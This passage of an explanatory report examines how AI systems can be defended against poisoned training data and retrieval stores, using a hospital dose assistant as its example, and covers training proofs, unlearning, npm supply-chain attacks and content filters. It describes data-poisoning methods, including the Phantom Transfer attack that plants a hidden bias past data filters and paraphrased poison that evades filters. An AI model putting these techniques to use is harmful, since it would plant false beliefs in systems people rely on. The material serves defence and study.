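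Verifiable Fine-Tuning sets out to prove the right thing, but its speed is hard to reconcile with the other results. At 16.8 seconds for 64 examples, it would need about 0.26 seconds per example, roughly a thousandth of the 278 seconds VeriLoRA needed for one example with its smallest model. A much smaller base model could explain part of the difference, but the description of the fine-tuning set-up doesn't give the model's size. Akgül and colleagues also used up to four GPUs and less exact arithmetic.

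Their figures are also inconsistent. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the paper gives 10,000, so the batches may have been smaller than stated. The proof size is more believable, since Kaizen had already produced a 1.36-megabyte proof that doesn't grow with the number of steps. Until someone repeats the timing tests on a named model, the hospital should plan with VeriLoRA's figures.

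*VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs for retrieval stores, designed to catch a provider that skips the search or makes false claims about its data. As with the training proofs, a document that was already poisoned when the hospital approved it would pass.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

A contractor can also prove that the change to the weights stays within a limit, without proving how it trained them. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) lets the hospital set this limit in advance on the overall size of the change, the number of weights that change, or the rank of the change. The rank is the number of simple patterns needed to build the change, and LoRA keeps it low.

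To prove that a change has rank r or less, the contractor represents the old and new weights as polynomials and commits to r pairs of simpler polynomials, f and g. The auditor picks a random point (x, y) and checks that

P_new(x, y) − P_old(x, y) = f₁(x)g₁(y) + ... + fᵣ(x)gᵣ(y)

If the rank is higher than r, the two sides almost certainly differ. Shang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, after rank-8 LoRA training. They used the rank check for one group of layers and the other two checks elsewhere. The complete proof was 1.7 megabytes and took 6.2 minutes to generate on one processor core and about 10 milliseconds to check. The prototype only simulated part of the cryptography, so timings may differ in a finished system.

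In separate tests, the rank check rejected all 500 rank-16 changes that were falsely declared as rank 8. The evidence for the check on overall size is less convincing. This check adds up the changes with random plus and minus signs 40 times and rejects the update if any total is too large. Shang and colleagues report that it rejected 498 of 500 changes that were 1.5 times the permitted size. But their formula sets the threshold at about 4.4 times the permitted size, and a change of that size would exceed the threshold in only about 13 percent of tests, so either the experiment used a different threshold or the result is wrong.

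Even a sound limit doesn't prevent poisoning, because a false dose fits easily into a rank-8 adapter. A limit is more useful for showing that the contractor didn't replace the model or change layers it had agreed to leave alone.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, set the limit according to the model's behaviour. They calculate a region around the current weights throughout which the model's average error on a chosen task stays below a set level. If an update leaves the region, their program moves the weights back to a nearby point inside it. The guarantee holds for any training data, including poisoned data. The program estimates the average error from a limited number of examples, so it also calculates the small probability that the guarantee is wrong.

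The hospital could use this method to protect the assistant's accuracy on a set of questions about drug interactions, but a false claim about anything outside that set could still get in. A region that protects the old answer to a dose question could also stop the model from learning the regulator's new limit. The experiments covered image recognition, hate-speech classification and adaptation to other languages, so they don't show how large a useful region would be for a leading model.

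### Which documents a stolen key puts in doubt

These methods show what went into an update, but the hospital may learn only later that some of it was bad. Suppose a thief copies the regulator's signing key on June 10, and the regulator discovers the theft and revokes the key on July 1. The hospital has years of notices signed with that key. Rejecting them all would remove most of its assistant's information about doses, but keeping them all could leave forgeries in place.

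The date written in a notice doesn't help, because the thief can sign a forgery and date it to May. An independent timestamp does, so the hospital can sort the notices as follows:

- Notices with an independent timestamp from before June 10 keep their status.
- Notices with a later timestamp are suspect until the regulator confirms them, for instance by signing a list of their hashes with its new key.
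- Notices without a timestamp are suspect whatever their date, unless the hospital's own protected log shows that they arrived before June 10.

If nobody knows when the theft happened, the cut-off has to be the last time the regulator can show that its key was safe. Without such evidence, every notice signed with the key is suspect. The timestamp service must use a separate key, or the thief could backdate the timestamps as well.

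The hospital then has to trace each suspect notice through its attestations to every passage, summary, agent's note and adapter that came from it. If each night's adapter starts from the previous one, a forgery that the contractor used on June 12 affects every adapter since then.

### How completely a document can be removed

Deleting a passage from a retrieval store immediately stops the model from retrieving that entry. But the same claim may survive in a duplicate, a summary, a knowledge graph or an agent's memory. Restoring an old backup can also bring it back. The hospital therefore needs to delete everything its records trace to the notice and put the notice's hash on a list of files to refuse.

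There is little research on how well such clean-ups work. For *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 135 studies on the security of retrieval systems. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 42 dealt with poisoning stored knowledge before retrieval. Only four of the 56 studies on defences dealt mainly with protecting, tracing or repairing stored knowledge.

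If the harm is in an adapter, removing the adapter restores the original weights exactly. To lose less of what the model has learned, the hospital could train one adapter per source and drop only the regulator's. It would still lose what that adapter had learned from genuine notices until it retrained the adapter on the confirmed ones.

This works only if the adapters were trained separately and kept separate. If the contractor trained the pharmacy's adapter while the regulator's was active, the pharmacy's may have adjusted to the forged notice. If the contractor merged an adapter into the base weights, the hospital needs an exact copy of that adapter or of the original base weights to undo the merge. Separate adapters may also work less well for questions that draw on several sources.

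Retraining from an earlier version is the most reliable way to remove the influence of bad documents from a model's weights. The hospital would restore the adapter from June 11 and repeat all the later nights of training without the suspect notices. The excluded documents would then have no influence on the result, but any copies the hospital overlooked would be used in training again. The amount of retraining grows with every night that passes before someone notices the problem, and the method works only if the hospital has kept its old adapters and their manifests.

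Dividing the documents into shards reduces the amount of retraining. The contractor trains a separate model or adapter on each shard, and the system combines their answers, for instance by a vote. If a bad notice was in only one of ten equal shards, the contractor retrains a tenth of the system. However, each part learns from less material, and the hospital has to run all ten. If an attacker gets documents into every shard, the contractor has to retrain everything, so it makes sense to keep each source's documents in one shard.

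The records behind a training proof show which step used which batch, which can make retraining more precise. Akgül and colleagues propose rerunning the affected steps without the unwanted documents and issuing a new proof. The old proof would remain mathematically valid, so the hospital would also have to revoke its approval of the old adapter.

Unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the current weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answer. One method trains the model to make that answer less likely, while using other examples to preserve the rest of its knowledge. Unlearning is quick but gives the weakest assurance. Researchers have brought back supposedly forgotten material by briefly training a model on related text or by storing its weights less precisely. They have also tested deliberately poisoned models and found that common unlearning methods can leave the attack's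 effects in place.

Asking the model directly about the dose is also a poor test of whether unlearning worked, as Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals showed. The hospital could use unlearning to reduce the harm while it prepares a retrained adapter, but it shouldn't treat the unlearned model as clean.

### Finding the document behind a bad answer

The hospital may also discover the problem when a doctor reports that the assistant stated a maximum dose of 400 milligrams. If the assistant uses retrieval, the hospital should have a log of the passages the model received for that answer. It can rerun the question, leaving out one passage at a time, to see which omissions change the answer.

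This fails when several passages support the same false claim, as in the Raspberry Pi experiment with a poisoned knowledge pack. The hospital should also remove all the passages from one source together. If the answer stays the same with every passage removed, the false dose is probably in the model's weights.

The hospital can use its nightly adapters to find which update introduced a wrong answer. If it has kept 21 of them, it can put the question to the middle one, see whether the answer is already wrong, and repeat the process with the half that contains the first bad night. This takes at most five tests, provided that the answer stayed wrong afterwards. The manifest for that night then gives a short list of suspect sources. The hospital can confirm its suspicion by repeating that night's training, leaving out one source at a time.

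Searching the list for "400 milligrams" is a sensible start, but it may miss the harmful document. Tian and Rizoiu found that poisoned models can make mistakes that nobody planted, so that document may not contain the wrong answer.

Influence estimates are another way to rank suspect documents. They use the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect its output, to estimate how the answer would change if a document had counted for less in training. The estimates are approximate and can take a lot of computation for a large model. They can also give low scores to many documents that are harmful only together. A high score is a good reason to repeat the training without a document, but it doesn't prove that the document caused the error.

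### When the weights no longer match the signed file

After the first update to a model's weights, their hash no longer matches the one the developer signed at release. A model that learns continuously would therefore fail this check after every update, honest or poisoned. If its operator turns the check off, nobody will notice when someone else changes the weights.

The easiest solution is to keep the released weights frozen and sign each adapter separately. If the weights have to change, the operator can sign a manifest for each new version that points back to the previous one, as in VAMP. For a model that adjusts its weights during every conversation, the operator would have to sign a manifest for each conversation or discard the changes when it ends.

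*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update a model without changing its released file. Developers often round each weight to one of 16 values to save space, so a range of exact values is stored as the same value. The method adds a small correction to each weight but keeps it within that range, so rounding the updated weights again reproduces the original file. The corrections are kept in a separate file, and the operator can subtract them to restore the released model exactly.

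Updated versions of published models from two open-weight families learned 83 to 99 percent of a set of real facts. In a series of six updates to an 8-billion-parameter model, all 6.9 billion weights the method covers still rounded to their stored values after each update. However, the space for corrections gradually runs out, and the operator then has to round the weights again, which produces a new file with a new hash.

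A matching hash also verifies only the released file, and the model behaves differently with the corrections loaded. In one series of six updates, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points. Liu and colleagues say that safety tests of the released model don't carry over to the updated one. An attacker could put a false dose into the corrections, and the released file would still pass its check. The operator therefore has to sign the corrections too, and verify that signature whenever the model loads them.

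## When the signature is valid and the document is harmful

A hospital that checks every signature can still load a harmful update if an attacker gets the real signer to sign it. The best-documented examples come from software distribution. Programmers build on packages of other people's code, and many of these packages now carry a signed attestation identifying the project and process that produced them. In May and June 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid attestations.

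### An attacker inside the release process

npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages. To reduce the risk from stolen passwords, it lets projects publish through an automated build service, which receives a short-lived token for each release. npm then adds an attestation automatically. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) described these tokens as credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused".

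On May 11, 2026, an attacker stole and used such tokens from TanStack, an open-source project that makes tools for building websites. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker proposed a change to the project's code, and an automated check ran it before anyone had approved it. The code left poisoned files in temporary storage that the real release process also used. About eight hours later, a maintainer approved an unrelated change, which started a release. The release process loaded the poisoned files, and the attacker's code took the token from the computer's memory and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages directly to npm in six minutes.

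Anyone who installed a malicious version ran a program that stole passwords and keys and tried to spread through the victim's own packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including the official package for calling Mistral AI's models from JavaScript.

The attestations correctly recorded that the packages came from TanStack's repository, its main branch and its usual release process on GitHub's machines. SLSA, the project behind a widely used standard for such attestations, concluded that they were indistinguishable from those on genuine packages. The attestations did not record whose code was running inside the release process.

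Unit 42 described the attestations as meeting SLSA's Level 3, but SLSA's analysis puts npm's system at Level 2. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from affecting one another or accessing the signing credentials. SLSA argues that this isolation would have blocked the attack. It would not have helped if a maintainer had approved malicious code.

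The hospital faces a similar risk when it extracts text from PDFs, because some come from strangers. If a malicious PDF can take over the extraction program, and that program holds the signing key, the attacker can change a dose in another document and sign the result. The hospital should process each file in isolation and keep the key in a separate service. That service needs its own evidence that the text came from the PDF, or it will sign whatever the extraction program sends.

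An outside researcher reported the TanStack attack about 20 minutes after it happened. TanStack had no alarm of its own and considers itself lucky that the malicious code broke the project's tests. Both release runs failed as a result, even though new packages had appeared, and SLSA points out that an alert for this mismatch could have exposed the attack within minutes. Removal took longer because other packages depended on most of the versions, so npm's rules stopped TanStack from withdrawing them and it had to wait for npm's staff.

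### A truthful record that nobody checked

Three weeks later, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious code editor extension, which gave the attacker control of a GitHub account. Red Hat found none of the compromised packages in its released products.

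Red Hat required a review for every change to its main branch. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), the attacker avoided this requirement by creating temporary branches, which are separate copies of the code, and putting a counterfeit release script in each with the same filename as the real one. npm checked the repository and the filename but apparently not the branch. BoostSecurity inferred this from what npm accepted, without seeing Red Hat's settings.

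The attestations named the temporary branches correctly. One malicious package came from a branch that existed for about a second, and the branch's name is still in the public log kept by Sigstore, the signing service. A user who accepted only packages from the main branch would have rejected that package but accepted TanStack's malicious packages, which came from the main branch.

A hospital can apply this lesson to the regulator's notices. Its trust list should name the process that issues approved dose limits, rather than cover every file that somebody at the regulator can sign. The attestation must then identify that process, and the hospital's software must check that it does.

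npm had already introduced an extra safeguard before the Red Hat attack. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced on May 22 that projects could hold each release in a queue until a maintainer approved it with a second login factor. BoostSecurity believes this would have stopped the Red Hat releases, but projects had to choose to use it. In September, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) described a stricter arrangement. Automated processes can now submit releases only to the queue unless a maintainer allows direct publishing, and nobody can approve a queued release until a malware scan has finished.

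Red Hat revoked the stolen credentials, fixed its protection against unauthorised changes and closed the incident on June 17. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack removed the unsafe check, emptied its shared storage and tightened its publishing controls.

### A camera that signed a picture it had not taken

A false claim can also enter the record at the start. On August 27, 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs using the C2PA standard. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, could make it sign an image from a camera without the signing feature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended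 the service on September 5.

Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nobody had stolen a key or altered the file after signing. Unlike TanStack's attestations, which were accurate in the limited claims they made, the camera had signed a false claim about where the picture came from.

Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued for the feature. In an email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon told customers that the credentials on their images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers therefore lost their proof too. After a key theft, independent timestamps can show which documents were signed before the theft, so those documents can still be trusted. But this flaw had existed since the feature's release, so there was no earlier period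 whose signatures could be trusted.

Revocation also worked poorly. A camera could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate. The available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted Horshack's images until he forced the check. Nearly a year later, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled.

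Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. This check addresses a different trick and applies only to photographs. A hospital that scans paper notices has a comparable problem because its scanner can sign an accurate scan of a forged letter.

### Honest sources that are wrong or out of date

Better security could have prevented all three failures, but it would not help when an honest publisher signs a mistake or when a notice becomes wrong after the regulator signs it.

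Sequence numbers and expiry dates work well if the regulator publishes all its current notices as one collection. They help little with a textbook chapter or journal article that gives the old dose, because its publisher may never issue a replacement. The hospital could set its own review date for each kind of document and link every dose in its store to the regulator's current notice. When the regulator changes the limit, the hospital can find older texts that conflict with the new one. It shouldn't delete them all, because a doctor may need to know which limit applied when a patient received the drug.

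Two honest authorities may also disagree. If regulators in two countries set limits of 40 and 20 milligrams, both notices can be genuine and current. The hospital has to decide which authority governs its patients, and the assistant must be given the country and date along with the number. A model trained on the limits without that information could learn either one.

### Genuine documents chosen to mislead

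An attacker who can choose which documents enter an update may not need to forge anything. Suppose two carmakers each recalled 12 models this year, and the newspaper signed an article about every recall. An employee at the car-buying company includes all 12 articles about one carmaker in the update, but only one about the other. Every article is authentic and accurate, and the company's manifest correctly lists the files. The assistant may still learn that the first carmaker's cars are much less safe.

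The newspaper could make such omissions visible by signing an index of everything it publishes each week. An auditor could then compare the index with the company's collection and ask why 11 articles are missing. The company could also commit to a selection rule in advance, such as taking every article about recalls. Neither measure helps if the newspaper itself gives one carmaker's recalls more coverage.

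An attacker can mislead users of a retrieval store by controlling which genuine passage the model receives, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis showed with altered embeddings. A hospital therefore has to protect the search settings and ranking as well as the documents.

### Many names and one owner

Agreement between sources is useful evidence only if they are independent. Suppose each of three websites has a 5 percent chance of publishing a particular false claim. If they work separately, the chance that all three publish it is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If one person owns all three, the chance is still one in 20. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

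Valid signatures from several sources don't show that the sources are independent, because one person can own several domains and get a valid certificate for each. Even honest publishers may depend on the same account without their readers knowing. On May 19, 2026, an attacker took over one npm maintainer's account and published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, according to Unit 42. A program that counted each package as a separate source would have recorded wide agreement.

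The hospital should count the people or organisations that control its sources, not the sources' keys. Ownership records, shared accounts and publication times can help identify who is in control. BoostSecurity connected releases from two Red Hat repositories because they appeared about a minute apart and came from the same account. A more patient attacker could use separate accounts and wait between posts, so a lack of visible links doesn't prove that sources are independent. Even a few planted sources can do more harm if the hospital lets corroborated claims skip other checks, as Metales and Grabenheinrich found.

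### True warnings without a signature

The malicious packages in the TanStack attack had valid attestations from TanStack. The first public warning was a post by an outside researcher, which a strict trust list could have excluded. Similarly, heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, discovered the Nikon flaw.

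An assistant that accepted information only from TanStack and Nikon would have missed both warnings until the companies confirmed them. For the hospital, the equivalent might be a nurse's report that a new batch of a drug is making patients ill. The report has no publisher, and the manufacturer's signed leaflet may contradict it.

The nurse's signature would not prove that the report is true. The hospital needs a way to handle such reports without treating them as established facts. It could store them separately, show them to doctors as unconfirmed, and ask a pharmacist to investigate. It should not train the model on them until the pharmacist has done so.

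### Who keeps the trust list

The hospital knows its own needs best, but a small clinic may not have the staff to judge hundreds of publishers. It would probably use a list from its software supplier. The supplier can review publishers more carefully, but one bad decision then affects every customer. SLSA describes a similar trade-off, in which "the trust root moves rather than disappears," when projects use a shared build process instead of writing their own.

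The keeper of a list may also have its own interests. When GitHub introduced publishing without long-lived tokens, it supported two build services, its own and GitLab's. There are good practical reasons to start with large services, but projects on other services had to keep using the older tokens. A similar rule for news could favour publishers that use the list keeper's products.

Governments can give a list of approved sources legal authority and a formal appeals process, but they can also exclude their critics from it. If the ministry that sets a dose limit also decides which sources the hospital may use, the assistant might never retrieve a study that finds the limit too high. An industry body might also be reluctant to list a patients' group that criticises its members.

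Signing also burdens small publishers. A local newspaper has to manage keys, renew certificates and respond quickly if a key is stolen, and a paper with a single editor can't provide two independent signatures. If such papers drop out, the car-buying assistant may miss the first reports of a local brake failure. Having fewer publishers on the list also makes each one a more valuable target for attackers.

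Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. A list keeper can publish its criteria and its reasons for each decision, allow appeals, and limit each publisher to certain subjects. The hospital can be strict about dose limits and still let doctors search a much wider range of medical writing, with unlisted sources clearly marked. It should also have someone regularly review a sample of what the list excludes, because no one can tell from the assistant's answers what is missing.

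### Requiring more than one signature

A second signer can stop an attacker who has taken over one person's account or an automated process, but only if both signatures are required. Otherwise, each additional signer gives attackers another account to target. TanStack had seven npm maintainers and therefore seven such accounts, according to its post-mortem.

Suppose each of seven accounts has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. If any one of them can publish alone, the chance that an attacker gets a usable account is

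1 − 0.98⁷ = 13.2%

If two accounts have to approve each release, the attacker needs at least two of them:

1 − 0.98⁷ − 7 × 0.02 × 0.98⁶ = 0.8%

Real accounts are less independent than this. The Red Hat attacker also changed project files to infect other developers who opened them. Signers should therefore use separate devices and ideally work for separate organisations.

The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland proposes that a second maintainer review and sign every release of the most popular 0.1 percent of npm packages. It argues that this would have stopped a malicious release of Axios, another widely used package, earlier in 2026. Like BoostSecurity's view of the Red Hat case, this is a judgement about what would have happened, not the result of a trial. The proposal also leaves out projects with only one maintainer, which the newsletter regards as already a risk.

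A second signature does little to catch an honest mistake if the second person checks only that the first has signed. At the regulator, a second pharmacist would have to compare the limit with the original safety data. Version 1.2 of the SLSA standard can record whether a review took place and who was involved, but not how carefully the reviewer read.

If a program can repeat a step exactly, a second operator can redo the step instead of approving its result. SLSA recommends independent "rebuilders", which produce a package from the same source on their own machines. The hospital could have a second contractor repeat its text extraction, although this would not correct a wrong dose in the original document.

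### Waiting before learning

Many software projects accept new package versions automatically. In the May 19 attack, the attacker gave malicious packages higher version numbers than the latest genuine ones so these projects would install them at the next opportunity. Waiting before installing a new version gives others time to discover the problem first.

Woodruff's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025) argued for such delays. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided most of them. The sample is small and can include only attacks that were discovered. The idea has nevertheless spread quickly. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) lists npm and several competing package managers among the tools that added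 waiting periods in 2025 and 2026. One of them, pnpm, now delays very new releases by default, according to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026).

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who delay updates rely on others to take the risk and find attacks. The TanStack case partly answers this. Researchers who monitor new packages found the attack, so a longer wait by ordinary users would not have delayed its discovery, though someone has to pay for that monitoring.

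Poisoned documents may take much longer to find than malicious software. One Red Hat file grew from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes, which a simple program can detect, but changing a dose from 40 to 400 adds only one character. The closest evidence for text is an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that a day's delay would catch most bad Wikipedia edits, but many volunteers look for those edits. A week's delay does little to protect against a poisoned specialist notice if nobody reads it that week.

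Waiting also fails to catch accidental flaws that take months to discover. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, gives the example of Spring4Shell, a flaw in published code that would have passed any waiting period.

For the hospital, the delay itself can be dangerous. If the regulator lowers a limit from 40 milligrams to 20, the assistant should not keep giving the old limit for another week. The hospital can put the signed notice in its retrieval store at once and wait before using it for training. It could also base its checks on the harm a change might do, for example by accepting a lower maximum immediately but asking a pharmacist to confirm a higher one.

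### Independent confirmation and public logs

Confirmation from a second source can stop a single compromised publisher, but many facts, such as a new dose limit, have only one original source. The hospital can instead confirm through a separate channel, such as a known telephone number, that the regulator issued the notice. This would catch a forgery made with a stolen key, but not an error in the regulator's own records.

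A public log, by contrast, helps people discover misuse rather than prevent it. It is a list of signatures that anyone can read and that its operator can add to but can't change without detection. If hospitals accept a notice only when its hash is in the log, a thief with the regulator's key has to leave a public entry for every forgery. The regulator can check the log every hour against its own list of notices and revoke the key as soon as it finds an entry for a notice it didn't issue. Confidential documents stay private because the log contains their hashes instead of their text.

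After the Red Hat attack, BoostSecurity could still read the name of the attacker's branch in Sigstore's log, even though npm had removed the package. But no check had used that information when the package came out. A regulator that adopts a log therefore also has to assign someone to watch it, with the authority to revoke a key at night or at a weekend.

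## Provenance compared with defences that inspect content

If a thief signs a false notice with the regulator's key, the notice will pass a signature check. A pharmacist who read the notice and saw a wrong maximum dose of 400 milligrams would probably stop it. Content-based defences try to automate the pharmacist's check, so in principle they can catch such a forgery, or an honest publisher's mistake. How often they succeed depends mostly on what information they have besides the text.

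### Filters for suspicious text

The simplest filters look for suspicious wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, or measure how unusual a text is. They can work well when an attack depends on unusual text. For example, attackers often begin a poisoned passage with the exact question they expect users to ask, so that the search system ranks the passage highly.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three filters for retrieved passages. A clustering filter groups the passages by meaning, using a different embedding model from the search, and keeps the largest group. A wording filter discards any passage whose first 20 tokens closely match the question. A consistency check has a language model answer the question without documents and drops passages that strongly contradict its answer. By default, the consistency check runs only when the other two filters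 disagree. With five poisoned passages per question, the attack success rate on three standard question sets fell from 67 to 3 percent, from 87 to 14 percent and from 64 to 4 percent.

An attacker who knows about the wording filter can paraphrase the question instead of repeating it. On one question set, such attacks succeeded 32 percent of the time. The consistency check reduced this to 15 percent but added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer. The check is supposed to let through passages that give evidence of a legitimate update, but an attacker can fabricate such evidence. The tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several years old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

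Filters that reject high-perplexity text can miss poison written by a language model, which is often more fluent than genuine web pages, as Bin Munir and colleagues point out. In their survey of retrieval security, Xu and colleagues describe a general mismatch in which attackers increasingly write fluent text that fits the collection, while many defences assume that poison stands out. They also found that about half of the attack studies dealt with broad targets, such as questions the attacker does not know in advance, but only two of the defence studies did.

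### Influence that no reader can find

Training data can also influence a model in ways that are not apparent from its text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model with the same starting weights came to prefer owls after training on those lists.

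*Phantom Transfer* (2026) turns this into a poisoning attack. The researchers had Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1 answer ordinary requests concisely while following a hidden instruction to write positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for that target, including "British", "Parliament" and "sterling". Another model, GPT-5.1-mini, rated each remaining answer three times for positive sentiment towards the target, and the researchers discarded any with a rating above zero.

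The remaining examples seemed to teach only concise writing, but they still carried the hidden association. The paper concludes that poisoning can survive defences that inspect the data. These filters had two advantages that a hospital would lack, because the researchers knew the target and explained the attack to the judge.

Here an honest record of origin would contain evidence that the text lacks. If an attestation named the model that wrote the examples and included its full instructions, an auditor could see that the model was told to favour the United Kingdom. A dishonest supplier would leave that instruction out and sign the rest, so the hospital should accept model-written training data only from suppliers it trusts to record the full instructions, or generate the data itself.

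### Checking claims against a reference

A list of correct doses makes a false dose much easier to catch. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues used this idea on a larger scale. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of the risks in health systems, recounts their finding that medical misinformation in 0.001 percent of the training tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text.

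Alber and colleagues' defence checked the model's answers instead of its training data. It compared the medical claims in each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts, and caught most of the harmful text. Such a check works the same way whether the error came from poisoned weights, a forged notice or a typo at the regulator.

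However, the check can catch only claims that the graph covers. A graph that links drugs to the diseases they treat may contain no maximum doses. If it lists a limit of 40 milligrams, the check will flag the regulator's new limit of 20 as an error until someone updates the graph. The hospital must then verify that the update is genuine, so it needs signatures and expiry dates for its reference data too. Metales and Grabenheinrich found that a judge model that relies on its own knowledge has the same difficulty with new facts.

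### Agreement among documents

A defender without a reference can compare the retrieved documents with one another. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate small model. It adds each of the ten retrieved passages separately to the question and measures how the small model's internal activity changes. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds a central point close to most of what remains of each change. It then drops the passages furthest from that point and keeps at most five.

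Quan and colleagues prove that the result contains no poison if fewer than half of the passages are poisoned and the poisoned ones differ enough from the clean ones in the small model's activity. A hospital cannot verify either condition during a real attack because it does not know which passages are poisoned.

The tests normally included one poisoned passage in ten. With the open-weight model Mistral-7B on a set of real search questions, the method cut the attack success rate from 40 to 4 percent. Five other defences left it between 10 and 40 percent. But with three of those five, the model answered 69 to 71 percent of questions correctly, compared with 63 percent with this method. The method also roughly doubled the time per question, from 0.49 to 0.99 seconds, and it can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. With Llama-3.1-8B on another question set, correct answers fell from 86 to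 72 percent.

The defence fails as the poisoned share of passages approaches half. With five poisoned passages in ten, Mistral answered only 31 percent of the search questions correctly. Nearly all the passages retrieved in the Raspberry Pi experiment were poisoned, so a rule that follows the majority would have accepted the poisoned content.

The same rule can discard a true correction. On the day the regulator lowers its limit, one notice gives 20 milligrams and perhaps nine older documents give 40, so the new notice is the outlier. The hospital can tell from the signed date and sequence number that the notice replaces the others, but the program that measures agreement does not use this information.

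### Training that outvotes a few examples

Some training methods put a mathematical limit on what a small number of poisoned examples can do. The usual approach is a vote among models trained on separate shards, the arrangement that also reduces retraining. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply it to language models. Each changed example affects one shard and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. An attacker who changes k examples therefore can't change the result if

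votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

This rule protects against any change, including harmless rewording. Ghitu and Wicker add a way to calculate how many examples an attacker would have to change to produce a specific harmful answer. They also extend the guarantee from single tokens to phrases and conversations.

One test divided 50,000 examples of choosing software tools into 500 shards and trained a separate adapter for a one-billion-parameter model on each shard. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The adapters chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent before training. Training took under two hours on one GPU, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because the GPU ran the 500 models one after another. Running them in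 parallel would restore the original speed but require far more hardware.

The vote also worked against practical attacks. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 percent of a dataset of human preferences and divided it into 20 shards. Attacks that had succeeded 40 to 49 percent of the time against a single model succeeded less than 6 percent of the time against the vote.

The hospital would have trouble using this method for a new dose limit. If the limit appears in a single notice, only one of the 500 adapters learns it, and the other 499 can outvote that adapter. The method is better suited to behaviour learned from many examples, such as which tool to use, than to facts that appear only once. For the same reason, it can suppress an isolated honest mistake.

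### Sharma's theorem about content filters

The vote in SMSR, the defence for shared agent memories, has a calculated limit on attack success. Sharma also offers a proof that content filters can never provide such a limit. The theorem covers any fixed rule that decides from a note and a question whether the model may read the note. It assumes that the attacker has unlimited computing power and can adapt to the filter, and that for every question there is fluent text whose embedding is as close to the question's as the attacker needs. According to the theorem, some harmful note will always pass, so no such filter can guarantee an attack success rate below 100 percent.

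In the proof, the attacker writes a long, fluent text about the question's subject and adds one false claim. The claim makes up so little of the text that it hardly changes the embedding, and the text still counts as relevant. Sharma concludes that the text passes any threshold test.

That step covers filters that admit notes for being relevant, but the theorem claims to cover every deterministic content filter. Three simple rules contradict it:

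- A filter that rejects every note admits no harmful one. It is useless, but the theorem would need to exclude it, for instance by requiring the filter to accept some honest notes.
- A filter with a built-in table of correct doses rejects a note that gives 400 milligrams, however fluent or relevant the note is. The proof deals with similarity and never with truth.
- A filter that accepts only texts whose hashes are on an approved list also decides from the text alone. To get past it, an attacker would need a different text with the same hash.

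The hash list is a provenance check, so the theorem doesn't separate the two kinds of defence as clearly as it seems to. The proof also assumes that the model will repeat the false claim once it reads the note, although one sentence in a long text might have no effect. The theorem doesn't cover random methods such as SMSR's own vote, or filters that compare several notes. Sharma's further conclusion, that a defence must record provenance when it stores a note, therefore does not follow.

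Suppose a filter has only the text of a notice that gives a limit of 20 milligrams. The regulator may have lowered the limit to 20, or an attacker may have invented the change. If the text is identical in both cases, a fixed filter must treat them the same way, so it either rejects the genuine notice or accepts the false one. To tell them apart, it needs more information, such as an up-to-date reference, other documents or a record of origin.

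### Origin filtering and citation checks on building regulations

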